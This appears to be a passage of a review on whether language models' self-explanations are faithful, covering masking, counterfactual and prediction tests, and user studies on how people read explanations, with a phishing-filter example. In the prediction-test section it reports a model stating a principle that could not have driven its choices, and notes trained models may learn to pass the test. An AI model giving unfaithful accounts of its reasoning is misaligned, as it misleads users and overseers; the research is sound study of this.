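Doi and colleagues tested two versions of Tulu 2, a model built on Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is the usual measure of its size). The tasks were to judge whether a social media post was positive or negative, decide how two sentences were logically related, and sort news titles by topic. In the main experiment, the model could list, redact or edit only one word.

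Masking the word the model listed changed its classification in only 12 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task. To see how much better a list could be, the researchers masked each word in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of the predicted class.

On 1,000 of the social media posts, masking the most influential word changed the smaller model's classification 34 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the word the model had named. For the larger model, the figures were 30 and 13 per cent. With only two classes, masking any other single word would rarely do better, because the most influential word is the one whose masking lowers the probability of the model's chosen class the most. The realistic maximum is therefore about a third rather than 100 per cent, though the models still did poorly against it.

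The researchers then used the most influential words to build 50,000 example explanations and trained the models to produce similar ones. Pass rates on new inputs rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and form. The pass rate for the smaller model's word lists on social media posts rose from 12 to 30 per cent, which is close to the maximum, and the rate for the larger model's counterfactuals rose from 30 to 60 per cent. Training on the correct classes instead had little effect or made the explanations worse, so the gain did not come from extra practice at the task.

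A model trained to list influential words also became better at redacting them and at writing counterfactuals. Training the larger model to list words for social media posts raised its pass rate by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news titles. Training on redactions or counterfactuals did not reliably improve results on new tasks.

These results call for caution because the researchers chose the training words by masking and then tested the explanations by masking or replacing words, so the models may have learned to pass this kind of test. Doi and colleagues reply that the trained model names different kinds of words for different tasks, such as "hate" for a post and "Iraq" for a news title. That rules out a fixed list of words, but a model could also choose suitable words for each task without having access to what drove its answer.

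The other concern is accuracy, since a method would not be worth using if it made explanations more faithful by making the classifier worse. The paper reports no significant drop after training, but in its results for news titles, accuracy fell from 75 to 53 per cent in the smaller model and from 82 to 60 per cent in the larger one after training on word lists.

The training also could not teach the models to cite absences. Its counterfactuals always replaced one word with another, so no example showed a model adding something that was missing.

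### When the model rewrites the input

Pass rates are much higher when there is no limit on how much of the text the model can change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families for minimal edits that would reverse their classifications of film reviews and sentence pairs. The next table shows the percentage of edits that reversed the classification with the simplest of three prompts.

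| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3 | 22 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82 | 87 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17 | 53 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94 | 94 |

Across all the models and prompts, each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. The researchers conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions.

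A model can pass this test without any information about itself, as long as it has learned what positive reviews look like. The plain prompt gives the model a review and the classifier's negative verdict, and asks for a version that the classifier would call positive. In the paper's example, a film that was dull, predictable and unengaging becomes engaging, enjoyable and surprising. The new verdict confirms that the model classifies the new text as positive, but it doesn't show which of the three complaints made the original negative, or whether changing one of them would have been enough.

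The test would be more informative if we also undid the edits one at a time to see which were necessary, and had a different model write edits for comparison. If the other model's edits reversed the classification just as often, the first model's success would reflect a shared knowledge of language rather than self-knowledge.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the editing fell on words that people had marked as evidence. This share rose with model size, from about 30 to 59 per cent for Qwen on film reviews. Asking the model to list the important words before editing them usually raised the share further and made the edits smaller. The researchers write that this prompt lowered faithfulness, but their results are mixed. Faithfulness was higher than with the plain prompt in 11 of 20 comparisons, but lower for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. These results suggest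 that an explanation can match human reasons more closely without being more faithful.

This measure is also biased against explanations that cite missing features. People can mark only text that is there, and an insertion counts as correct only if it falls inside a marked passage. A model that adds the recipient's name at the top of a phishing message, where nobody has marked anything, would lose points even if the missing name was the reason it classified the message as phishing.

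### When one verdict gets two explanations

Another way to test stated reasons is to ask for two kinds and compare them. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, where the task was to decide whether two database records, such as two shops' camera listings, describe the same thing. They tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on ten data sets.

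Each model gave a verdict, a score for the importance of every feature, and an edited pair of records that should reverse the verdict. In the researchers' example, one record lists a Nikon D850 and the other a Nikon D750. A model that says they differ should give "D850" and "D750" high scores, and its edit should change one into the other. The researchers measured how much of the total importance fell on the features that the edit changed:

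Alignment = importance of the changed features / importance of all features

When the features were whole fields, such as "model" or "sensor", average alignment was 0.72 to 0.78 for ChatGPT-5, 0.28 to 0.43 for Claude and 0.06 to 0.34 for Llama. Average alignment never exceeded 0.25 when the features were single words.

Low alignment can mislead because two correct explanations can disagree. With an all-zero baseline, only the password request and the link in our flagged message get any credit, while the pertinent negative changes only the name and the sender, so the alignment is 0 even though both explanations are correct. Such disagreement is especially likely when one explanation cites present features and the other adds absent ones. High alignment can also mislead, because an edit that changes every feature automatically scores 1.

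A more serious problem is that the scores change with the prompt. The researchers asked for explanations with a plain prompt, with a request to reason step by step, and with ten worked examples. They then compared the resulting rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was often between 0 and 0.5 for Llama and Claude, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The prompts may have changed how the models reached their verdicts, in which case different explanations could each be faithful. But a user who sees only one explanation can't tell that a slightly different request would have produced another.

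Another test removed the top-ranked features and measured how quickly the model's answers got worse. It compared those answers with the correct ones, not with the model's original answers. If the model was wrong at first and removing a feature corrected it, the test counts that against the explanation, even though the feature clearly mattered.

Teofili and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are often unstable and only weakly faithful. Methods that change the records and run the model again were more trustworthy but took far more computation. Their system, Ellmer, combines the two. It collects the features that a model names under several prompts, treats them as guesses, and concentrates the tests on them, which reduces the computation by up to a factor of ten.

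### Predicting the model's next answer

The most favourable evidence comes from a test that doesn't ask whether the cited features were decisive. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with similar inputs. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a second, slightly different question. The observer predicts the model's answer to the second question, once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

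Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In our message filter example, ten messages differ from the flagged one in one or two of the four features. The filter still flags the four with one change but passes the six with two. Suppose the observer assumes the verdict stays the same when given no explanation, and takes the cited reason as the whole rule when given one.

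| Explanation | Correct predictions out of 10 | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – |
| "It has a spelling mistake" | 4 | 0% |
| "It asks for your password" | 6 | 33% |
| "It does not address you by name" | 6 | 33% |
| "It has at least three of four warning signs" | 10 | 100% |

The last explanation, which counts both the missing name and the unknown sender as warning signs, describes this filter exactly. The two explanations above it each cite one real factor. Both would fail a test that changes the cited feature and checks whether the verdict changes, because neither change is enough by itself, but on this test they get a third of the possible gain. This test also works the same way for present and absent features, as long as the related inputs include some where the missing feature is present.

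Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They turned rows from seven public data sets into short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may be about to leave. Each related question described another row from the same data set that differed in at most two features, so every case was realistic. They used 1,000 pairs from each data set and five language models as observers.

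Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent. By subject, the gain ranged from 6 per cent for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents to 43 per cent for diabetes. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were "highly misleading", the researchers' term for those that led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing and let four men die, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to do nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The stated principle sounds reasonable but applies equally to both cases, so it can't have been the reason for the model's choices.

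An explanation might also help observers only because it describes how any sensible model would approach the question. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
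| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than other models' in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has some privileged knowledge of itself. The table supports that, but it also shows that little of the gain depends on such knowledge. Another model's explanation achieved about nine-tenths as much, although that model could not know how the first one reached its answer. Most of what the observers learned was therefore the kind of reason that usually justifies such an answer. This is useful for prediction, but we would expect the same from explanations that are plausible and not specifically faithful.

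Several of the descriptions state absences, such as no exercise-induced angina or no radiation therapy, so some pairs test them, but the main results combine absences with every other kind of feature. In the breast cancer data, misleading explanations were most strongly associated with changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy. But that is one feature in one data set, and the change went in both directions, so it is little evidence about absences in general.

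### Why the findings differ

These studies test different things, so their headline results may not contradict each other, even though they seem to. The same model could do well on one test and badly on another.

| Study | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doi and colleagues | Does masking the one word the model names change its verdict? | 12–25% before training, 20–46% after |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Does the model's own rewritten text get the other verdict? | 3–95% with the plain prompt, mostly depending on model size |
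| Teofili and colleagues | Do a model's scores and its edits concern the same features? | Average alignment of 0.06–0.78 for fields, 0.03–0.25 for words |
| Mayne and colleagues | Does the explanation help an observer predict similar cases? | 11–37% of the possible improvement |

One-word explanations face the hardest test, because often no single word is decisive. Rewriting a text is easier and takes less self-knowledge. Prediction tests give partial credit for any factor that matters, and also for general knowledge about the subject. The type of test accounts for only part of the gap in scores, because the models also differ. The lowest scores come from small models and from Tulu 2, whose base model dates from 2023.

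If a model's explanation is "flagged because it does not use your name", the prediction study gives some reason to expect that the model responds to features like the name, but only a test on this message can show that the missing name affected this verdict.

### Whether these tests suit language models

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion piece without experiments, argues that tests which change the input are unsuitable for self-explanations. It raises three difficulties.

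Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a verdict may change by chance. They also react to details that should not matter, such as a comma or a capital letter, so the form of an edit alone may change the verdict. A model may also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, for example by still reporting a sentiment after the tester has removed every word that expresses one.

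We can account for chance by repeating the run. Suppose a model flags a message in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 6 of 20 after we add the recipient's name. The difference of 12 runs is too large to attribute to chance, whereas a single run of each version would prove little. Mayne and colleagues measured how much chance mattered in their test by asking two models the same questions many times. An observer who always predicted the most common answer of one model, Qwen 3 32B, would have achieved a normalised gain of 78 per cent. The actual gain was 36 per cent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

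Control edits such as "Dear customer" account for the model's sensitivity to small details. Testers can also vary the punctuation of the original message to see how often trivial changes alter the verdict. They can avoid artificial edits by using naturally occurring cases, as Mayne and colleagues did.

The third difficulty is partly an argument for testing. If a model gives the same answer without the words cited in its explanation, that can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, as Herrewijnen and colleagues concede. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the remaining words may have been enough to produce the same answer.

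They also argue that self-explanations are unlikely to be faithful, since a model has no access to the process that produces its answers. The small advantage of models' own explanations over those of other models is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Part of that advantage may come from models that write out their reasoning before answering and can refer back to it. But the Gemma 3 models' explanations also had an advantage, even though these models don't write out their reasoning first.

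They also object that asking a model for reasons can change its answer, so the verdict it gives with an explanation may not be the one it would give without one. If a mail system classifies messages without asking for reasons, a tester should first check that the verdict stays the same when the prompt also asks for them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions and act. They want this in addition to faithfulness, and accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Their proposal therefore still needs some test of faithfulness, and their objections are better read as precautions for running one.

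### Why mentioning an absence earns no credit for faithfulness

A different way to judge stated reasons is to score them. Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, trained a language model to reason about medical cases and evaluated it this way. Three other language models gave each piece of reasoning 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria. One criterion, "information utilization", covers the use of pertinent negatives, in the medical sense of relevant findings that are absent.

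The reference case is a 55-year-old man with crushing chest pain and a heart tracing that points to a heart attack. His pain isn't related to breathing, and neither leg is swollen. An answer gets 1 point if it cites only the pain and the tracing, and 2 if it also explains that the missing symptoms make a blood clot in the lung less likely.

This is a sensible way to judge whether an answer would be useful to a doctor, who needs to know that someone has considered the alternatives. But the markers see only the case and the written reasoning. They never change the case and run the model again, so they can't tell whether the absence of leg swelling affected the diagnosis. A model could recognise a heart attack from the tracing alone, add the sentence about leg swelling because good case reports include such sentences, and still get full marks.

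Another criterion, "evidence faithfulness", has a confusing name. It measures whether the reasoning sticks to the facts in the patient's notes and invents nothing, not whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model called AlphaMed gave its diagnosis of a skin condition before comparing the possible answers, then argued towards the same diagnosis. Its reasoning scored 0 for logical coherence because it was circular, but 2 for evidence faithfulness because it reported the patient's symptoms and test results correctly.

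Under this scheme, the model trained by Mu and colleagues averaged 8.64 points out of 10, compared with 7.89 for its best rival. Human experts also marked 500 of the answers, and their marks were within half a point of the language models' marks 73.6 per cent of the time. This agreement shows that the language models judge the writing roughly as people do. Neither the experts nor the language models could see what had produced the diagnosis, so their marks don't measure whether the explanations are faithful.

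The training is another reason for caution. Part of the reward depended on how many of the concepts and connections in a reference argument, written by another language model, appeared in the model's reasoning. This teaches the model what a good argument for the diagnosis contains. It may also lead the model to reason that way, but we can't tell from a higher score whether it has.

To test the claim about leg swelling, we could change "no leg swelling" to "swelling in the left leg", change nothing else, and see whether the model now rates a blood clot in the lung as more likely. If its answer stays the same over repeated runs, the sentence about the missing swelling was medically sound but probably didn't state one of the model's reasons.

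## How people read an explanation that cites something missing

Someone told that a message was flagged partly because it lacked the recipient's name may misunderstand the explanation, even if we have confirmed it by adding the name and running the model again. People find it harder to learn from what is missing than from what is present, and they often read more into an explanation than it supports.

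### The feature-positive effect

In 1969 and 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury reported on how animals learn to distinguish two signals that differ in a single feature. In one experiment, pigeons saw a lighted key on every trial, and on some trials the key had a black dot. One group got food only when the dot was there, the other only when it was missing. The dot was equally informative for both groups, but the birds for which it signalled food learned the difference much better. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect and have since found it in several other species and in people.

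*Mechanisms of object recognition*, which covers research on pigeons, attributes the effect to learning from errors. When the dot signals food, the bird sees the dot every time it is rewarded. When the dot signals no food, the bird must learn to expect food from everything else it sees before it can learn that the dot cancels that expectation.

People show a similar asymmetry when they search a display. They find a circle with a line through it equally fast however many plain circles surround it, but they take longer to find a plain circle with each additional circle that has a line. The effect isn't universal, though. In one set of experiments with young children, most of those who had to learn from a missing feature made no errors.

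The pigeons also had to discover the rule themselves, whereas someone reading an explanation is told it. The feature-positive effect may therefore be better evidence of why people overlook a missing greeting than of whether they understand a sentence that says it is missing.

### What helps people notice an absence

In *Making Absence Visible*, Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people bar charts about energy sources, incomes and political regimes. Each chart included an unnamed place, "E1", that was concentrated in one category and had little or nothing in some of the others. Half the participants saw E1 next to the world average, and half saw it next to two or three real examples, such as Costa Rica, Cuba and France.

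Participants first answered an open question about how E1 compared with the rest of the chart. They then saw the same charts again and were asked what they would expect to see in E1 that was missing or very small. A language model judged whether each answer expressed an absence, and it was right for 92 per cent of the 120 answers that a linguist also coded. The table shows how often people mentioned an absence.

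| Reference | Open question | Question about what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| World average | 31% | 88% |
| Two or three examples | 50% | 91% |

Ben Shoshan and colleagues suggest that examples helped because people had to work out for themselves what was normal, which made them notice exceptions. A simpler possibility is that a missing hydropower bar is easier to notice when several other charts have one. The advantage of examples was clear only for energy, at 58 per cent against 28. For the other two topics, the difference was 14 percentage points, which could be chance. The test on the combined figures also treats 300 answers as independent, although each person gave three.

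The prompt had a much larger effect, but the figures exaggerate it. The prompted question always came second, after people had studied the charts. It also asked for an absence, so almost any cooperative answer would mention one, and the scoring didn't check whether the answer named the right category. The result shows that people can describe an absence when asked, but not how many had overlooked it before.

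An explanation that cites a missing feature already prompts the reader to notice the absence, but it usually gives them nothing to compare it with. "It does not use your name" means little to someone who doesn't know whether such messages normally do. Showing two earlier messages from the same bank that greet the reader by name might help more than a statement about messages in general, though the study tested charts, not explanations of this kind.

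Pointing out an absence can also give it too much weight. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* reports that people judging products usually ignore missing information until a cue draws attention to it. They then want the information and adjust their judgement to allow for the gap. A reader might do the same when told that a name is missing. The sentence "It does not use your name" doesn't show how much the absence affected the classification. For our message, we got an attribution of 1.08 with one set of reference data and 0.18 with another.

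### Adding what is missing or removing what is there

We can describe a missing feature as a fact ("it did not use your name") or as an addition ("if it had used your name"). We can also describe a present feature as a fact ("it asked for your password") or as a removal ("if it had not asked for your password"). If people find negatives harder, the easiest wording would state present features as facts and missing ones as additions, because neither needs the word "not". This is a guess, since there seems to be no experiment that compares the two kinds of wording directly.

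The closest evidence compares counterfactual reasons with causal ones. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people to predict whether an app would classify drivers as over the legal alcohol limit. The app used the driver's weight and gender, the units drunk, the duration of drinking, and whether the driver's stomach was full or empty. One group saw counterfactual reasons, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another saw causal reasons, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A third group saw only the outcome. After 40 cases with feedback, everyone predicted another 40 without explanations or feedback.

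| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reasons | 64% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal reasons | 61% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent. The only reliable difference in accuracy was between counterfactual reasons and no reasons. People were still more satisfied with counterfactual reasons than with causal ones, and trusted the app more, so their preference is poor evidence of how much they understood.

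The cases included both removals, such as drinking less, and additions, such as having a full stomach, but Warren and colleagues didn't report them separately. They found that people made better predictions when considering gender or stomach fullness, which had two values each, than when considering weight or duration, which had dozens. People also improved with practice only on the two-valued features. This happened whichever explanation they saw, so it was due to the features rather than the wording. It is mildly encouraging for explanations that cite absences, because a feature such as a name in the greeting also has two values, present or absent.

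Counterfactual wording demands more of the reader, who has to keep in mind both what happened and what would have happened. Warren and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which people who heard a causal statement looked at one picture, while those who heard a counterfactual looked at several.

It also makes a stronger claim, because "if it had used your name, the filter would have let it through" means that the missing name decided the outcome, not just that it contributed. The explanation that lists our message's four warning signs is true, but rewriting them as four "if" sentences would make all four false, because no single feature was decisive.

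### What readers add to the explanation

People can understand every word of a faithful explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations were for models that predicted a high or low risk of disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). One explanation was that the prediction would have been low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30.

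For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. With counterfactual explanations, the other statement was about how important the two listed features were. A list of changes that would alter the result doesn't show this, because other features may matter more but be harder to change.

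For counterfactuals, 53 per cent of participants judged the first statement correctly, and only 39 per cent recognised that they couldn't infer the second. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33 per cent, but 39 per cent was still the best result on the second statement among the four types of explanation in the study. Participants shown a diagram of how two features affected the prediction did better on the first statement, at 85 per cent, but worse on the second. With bar charts of feature importance, the people who inferred too much were also more confident than those who didn't. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand can mislead people more.

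The models were simple enough to guarantee that every explanation was faithful, so the mistakes came from how people read the explanations. Tests that remove or insert features cannot detect these mistakes because they check whether an explanation matches the model, not what the reader believes afterwards.

If readers assume that the listed features are the most important ones, they may also assume that unlisted features don't matter. This is dangerous with a phishing message. Our filter treats a request for a password and a link as separate warning signs, but someone who reads "the filter flagged this because it asks for your password" may decide not to type the password and still click the link, because the explanation didn't mention it.

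Another mistake is to read a joint condition as two separate ones. The pertinent negative for our message is the missing name together with the unknown sender, but these sound like two separate faults when only "and" joins them. The glucose and BMI example also joins two changes with "and", and nearly half the participants misjudged the statement about what the changes would do. We can't tell from this how many of them split the pair, but it gives little reason to expect that "and" is enough to make readers treat the two parts as one condition.

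Sometimes an explanation cites a word that is in the text but matters because of something absent. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained classifiers on Amazon reviews and found that the word "problems" predicted a positive review, because people who like a product often write "no problems" or "without any problems". The word "fit" predicted a negative review of car products, because customers mention fit when a part doesn't fit and take it for granted when it does.

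Qu and colleagues gave 300 people words like these and asked which sentiment each one predicted and whether the classifier should treat it as strong evidence. With no help, participants chose the right sentiment half the time and got both answers right a quarter of the time, no better than guessing.

A pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word made people's answers more accurate, but they didn't find it more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than no help. Common phrases containing the word made people better at describing situations in which someone might use it. Combining the pie chart with phrases or sample reviews gave the best results. None of these aids made people more confident in their judgements.

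The right answer to the question about strong evidence was always yes, so a tool that only made people more willing to agree with the classifier would have scored well. The phrases explain why the word is common in positive reviews, but not how the classifier works, because it counted single words and never recognised "no problems" as a phrase.

An explanation that cites a missing feature can include a reason to expect that feature. For example, "Your bank greets you by name, and this message does not" gives a reason that "no name in greeting" leaves out. Such reasons need caution, because the bank's habits explain why a missing name is suspicious even if the model has learned nothing about the bank.

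People may also take a cited absence as advice about other messages. Someone who reads "The filter flagged this because it does not use your name" may conclude that messages that use their name are safe, although a phisher can easily find out a name. The filter would still have flagged our message if it had used the name, but someone who had learned the wrong rule would have believed the message. The explanation covers only one message with everything else held fixed, which is a much narrower claim than a rule for judging the next one.

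### One alternative or a range

A counterfactual usually describes a single alternative, such as a house with 110 square metres of living space, so a reader can't tell whether 105 or 115 would have had the same effect. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues compared the two in an online experiment with 236 people (*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, 2026). The model estimated house prices from ten features, so this was not a classification task. Each participant saw single-point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, feature importance scores, or no explanation. The counterfactuals showed what would have lowered the model's estimate by 50,000.

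In the first 20 trials, people saw the model's estimate with its explanation and then guessed the true price. People shown intervals made smaller errors than those given no explanation, but the other two groups did not differ reliably from those given none. In the next 20 trials, people saw only the house and guessed both the true price and the model's estimate. The type of explanation made no reliable difference to these guesses.

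The researchers treat accuracy in the first part as a sign that people understood the model. But the model's estimate was on the screen, so people could improve their guesses by moving closer to it without understanding how the model worked. Predicting the model's estimate is a better test of understanding, and intervals didn't help people do that.

To measure reliance, the researchers had people choose between the model's estimate and their own in the last 30 trials, where smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a gift card. People who had seen intervals chose the model more often than those who had seen no explanations. In half of these trials, the researchers hid three of the ten features. All groups then chose the model more than half the time, and the explanations they had seen earlier made no reliable difference. Perhaps people who know they lack information turn to the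 model whatever explanations they have seen.

Intervals differed significantly only from no explanation, not from single points or importance scores, although Röber and colleagues write that their results establish the superiority of intervals. In the first part, single points fell just short of a significant difference from no explanation, but that doesn't show they are worse than intervals. The researchers also didn't vary the model's accuracy, so the extra reliance shows that people chose the model more often, not that they had learned when to choose it.

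A missing name has no numerical range, but a writer can still describe either one alternative ("if it had begun 'Dear Maria'") or a group of them ("if it had greeted you by name"). The broader description is more useful, but it is true only if the result holds for most such greetings, which takes more testing to establish.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have been writing short lists of reasons for turning applicants down for decades. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the rules as they stood then. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, required lenders to list every principal reason for a denial. In practice, notices list no more than four.

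The regulation's sample form puts all these reasons in one list, though they differ in what, if anything, is missing. "Bankruptcy" is something present in the applicant's record. "No credit file" is an absence. "Unable to verify income" means that the lender doesn't know the applicant's income, not that the applicant has none. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is a shortfall. An applicant should respond to each of these differently, for instance by sending a payslip if the lender couldn't verify their income.

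The official interpretation of the regulation also allows lenders to cite "length of residence" in a notice without saying that it was too short. Barocas and colleagues point out that the reader may then not know which way to improve. In their hypothetical model, spending two to four years in a job raises an applicant's score but staying for five or more lowers it, so "length of employment" could mean too little time or too much.

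A reason can justify a decision or offer advice, and the two aims favour different features. The official interpretation suggests methods that compare the applicant with an average and pick out the largest shortfalls. These shortfalls show what counted most against the applicant, who may be unable to change them. A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would lead to approval, which is more useful to someone who plans to apply again. But it could hide that the decision depended mainly on something like race, and suggest that the applicant had control over the outcome. That would be a serious failure under a law meant to prevent discrimination.

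Good advice can fail if it doesn't say what else must stay the same. Suppose a lender tells an applicant to earn more, and she finds a better-paid job. If the model also uses length of employment, the new job resets it to zero and the lender may refuse her again. Waiting for a raise at her old job would have improved both features. The lender's explanation was true with everything else fixed, but she couldn't know which other features she had to keep fixed.

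Which change counts as smallest also depends on how the lender compares features. Based on their data, one lender may treat a year of employment as equivalent to $5,000 of income and another may treat it as equivalent to $10,000, so the two could give the same person different reasons. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for her. The lender could give better advice if it asked about her health, family and plans, but that would intrude on her privacy. It could also offer several alternatives and let her choose, though enough of these would eventually reveal the model. Barocas and colleagues worry most about the power this leaves with the lender, which could, for example, tell her how to qualify for its most profitable loan but not how to get a lower interest rate.

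Their examples are hypothetical, and they don't measure how applicants read real notices. But the conflict between justification and advice applies equally to a mail filter. The recipient of a phishing message can't change it and needs to know why not to trust it. One sentence will rarely explain that and also tell a company whose genuine message was flagged what it needs to change.

### Rewriting the phishing explanation

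The table gives four sentences about our message that are easy to misread, with clearer versions for the recipient.

| Sentence | Likely misreading | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| "It does not use your name." | A name would have been enough to clear it. | "If this message had used your name and come from a sender you know, the filter would have let it through. One of the two would not have been enough." |
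| "It asks for your password." | The link is safe. | "It asks for your password, and its link does not match the sender. Do not click the link." |
| "Genuine messages use your name." | Any message that uses your name is genuine. | "Most of your messages use your name, and this one does not. A phishing message can use your name too." |
| "Unknown sender." | The filter checked and found no earlier contact, when in fact the record is missing. | "We could not check who sent this message." |

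The last rewrite applies only when the record is missing. If the filter did check the sender, a better sentence is "You have not had a message from this sender before."

If a company's genuine message has the same four features, the explanation should be advice: "Greet the recipient by name and send from an address they already know. You need to do both, and the rest of the message should stay as it is."

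These versions are longer, and nobody has tested them on readers. A researcher could show people the explanation and a copy of the message with only the name added, then ask what the filter would do, with "can't tell" as a possible answer.

Our filter is simple enough to explain completely, if its owner is willing to let phishers learn the rule too. The explanation could read, "This message has all four warning signs the filter checks for. It asks for your password, its link does not match the sender, it does not use your name, and it does not come from a sender you know. The filter flags any message with at least three of these signs."

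## Measuring whether an explanation makes trust more accurate

An explanation makes trust more accurate only if it helps people accept the filter's right verdicts and reject its wrong ones. Someone can understand an explanation perfectly and still accept a wrong verdict. To measure whether explanations help, researchers have to show people verdicts already known to be right or wrong, and compare which ones they accept with and without explanations.

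*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 0.7 per cent of papers in the field tested their explanations on people. In many of those tests, participants only said whether they found the method explainable, or chose between the new explanation and one with obvious flaws, such as grammatical errors. Neither kind of test can show whether participants noticed when the AI's answer was wrong.

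### What a user study needs

The comparison group should see the AI's answer without an explanation, because if it sees no answer, an improvement in the other group may come from the answer alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, and a random half also saw an explanation in words. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so they could not choose the measure with the most favorable result afterwards.

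Researchers also need to know which answers are wrong and include enough of them. In the car-price experiment, three car experts judged each price without seeing the AI's verdict, and the researchers selected cars so that the AI was right for 75 per cent of them. If the AI is nearly always right, there are too few errors to show whether people can spot one, and accepting everything works well. Even at 75 per cent, a participant who accepted every verdict would have scored higher than every group's average, and those averages ranged from 62 to 67 per cent. Accuracy can therefore rise just because people accept more verdicts, as it did in this experiment. Too many errors, however, may make participants warier than they would be of a real filter that is wrong about one message in a hundred.

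The task should be too hard for people to solve themselves, or they won't need the explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Among participants who saw only the AI's answer, those who said they knew the solution judged that answer correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who said they could not solve the problem. But people also need enough background to follow an explanation, which is why the researchers didn't recruit complete beginners. In a phishing study, researchers could find out which messages are too easy by first showing them to a pilot group without any verdicts.

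Questionnaires and interviews can't replace a record of what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so reported trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users of a prototype welcomed its explanations and spent time looking at them. Several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of it people accepted. It also helps to give participants a reason to try. Palod and colleagues, for example, paid 25 cents for each correct judgement.

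Finally, a study needs enough participants. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88 per cent gave no reason for their sample size, yet 68 per cent of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. Researchers can miss a real effect if the sample is small, and even a trivial difference can be statistically significant if the sample is very large, so they should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

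Suppose an explanation would be worth having if it cut the share of wrong answers people accept from 53 to 47 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this drop, a study needs each group to judge about 1,100 wrong answers. If each person sees four wrong answers, that takes about 270 people per group, and more in practice, because one person's judgements tend to be alike.

### Counting the answers people accept

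Three rates describe what people do with the AI's answers:

Acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted / right answers shown

Acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers shown

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Despite its name, Palod and colleagues' "false trust" measures behaviour, not a feeling. It would be zero if reliance were perfectly appropriate.

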